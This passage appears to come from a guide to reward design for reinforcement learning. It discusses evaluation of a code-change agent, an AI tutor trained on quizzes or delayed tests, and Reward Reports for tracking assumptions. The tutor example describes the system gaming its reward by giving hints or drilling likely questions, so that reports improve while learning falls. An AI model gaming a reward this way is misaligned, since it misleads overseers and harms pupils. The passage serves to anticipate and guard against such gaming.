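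A sensible plan would use locked and hidden tests as the reward and maintainers' blind verdicts as the held-out evaluation. At 20 minutes a change, 200 verdicts take about 67 hours, so the team will have time for only a few rounds of review and should plan a short run. It should also follow merged changes for some months and count how many need to be reverted or repaired. If the team can't get enough reviews, it is safer to use supervised training on changes that maintainers accepted and choose among a few drafts. The team should require much stronger evidence for an agent that deploys its own changes without review.

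Exam results arrive far too slowly to train a tutoring system with reinforcement learning, since a three-year project allows at most three rounds of them. Daily quizzes would allow hundreds of rounds, but the system could raise quiz marks by giving hints until the pupil got the answer, or by drilling the questions most likely to come up. Every weekly report might then improve even if pupils were learning less.

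The team could instead train the tutor on good teachers' lessons and on teachers' choices between explanations, then compare it with the existing teaching in a randomised trial. Detecting an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation in exam marks takes at least 800 pupils in each group, and about 1,600 to do so four times out of five. Meanwhile, the team could test pupils on unfamiliar problems, without help, four weeks after each topic. Scores on this test would be harder to inflate than quiz scores, and there would be time for about six rounds in a school year. If several trials showed that better results on the test went with better exam marks, a short run of reinforcement learning on it would be reasonable. Human teachers also plan lessons around imperfect tests, so the tutor only has to do better than the teaching pupils would otherwise get.

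### Recording the decision in a Reward Report

These judgements depend on assumptions that may stop being true after release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for tracking those assumptions. Its six sections cover basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation, and plans for maintenance.

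The most relevant section covers what the system optimises. Designers list the measures in the reward, those they used for tuning but left out of the reward, and any others that somebody should monitor, and they explain why they left out this last group. They also describe known cases of reward hacking in the field and explain what they expect to gain over a fixed model or hand-written rules. For the tutor, the reward might include the four-week test, lesson length might be a tuning measure, and differences between groups of pupils might be something to monitor.

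The report has a schedule for revision, a list of events that trigger an early one, and a log of what changed and why, unlike a one-off safety review. For the tutor, a fall in exam marks or a new syllabus might trigger an early revision. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same approach for systems that designers keep updating with new data, whether or not those systems use reinforcement learning.

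Some changes to watch for happen outside the system. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of editors who change their headlines to suit a news recommender. Schools might similarly start teaching to the tutor's four-week test, which would then predict exam marks less well even if the tutor had not changed. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller, but don't test whether teams that write these reports catch problems sooner.
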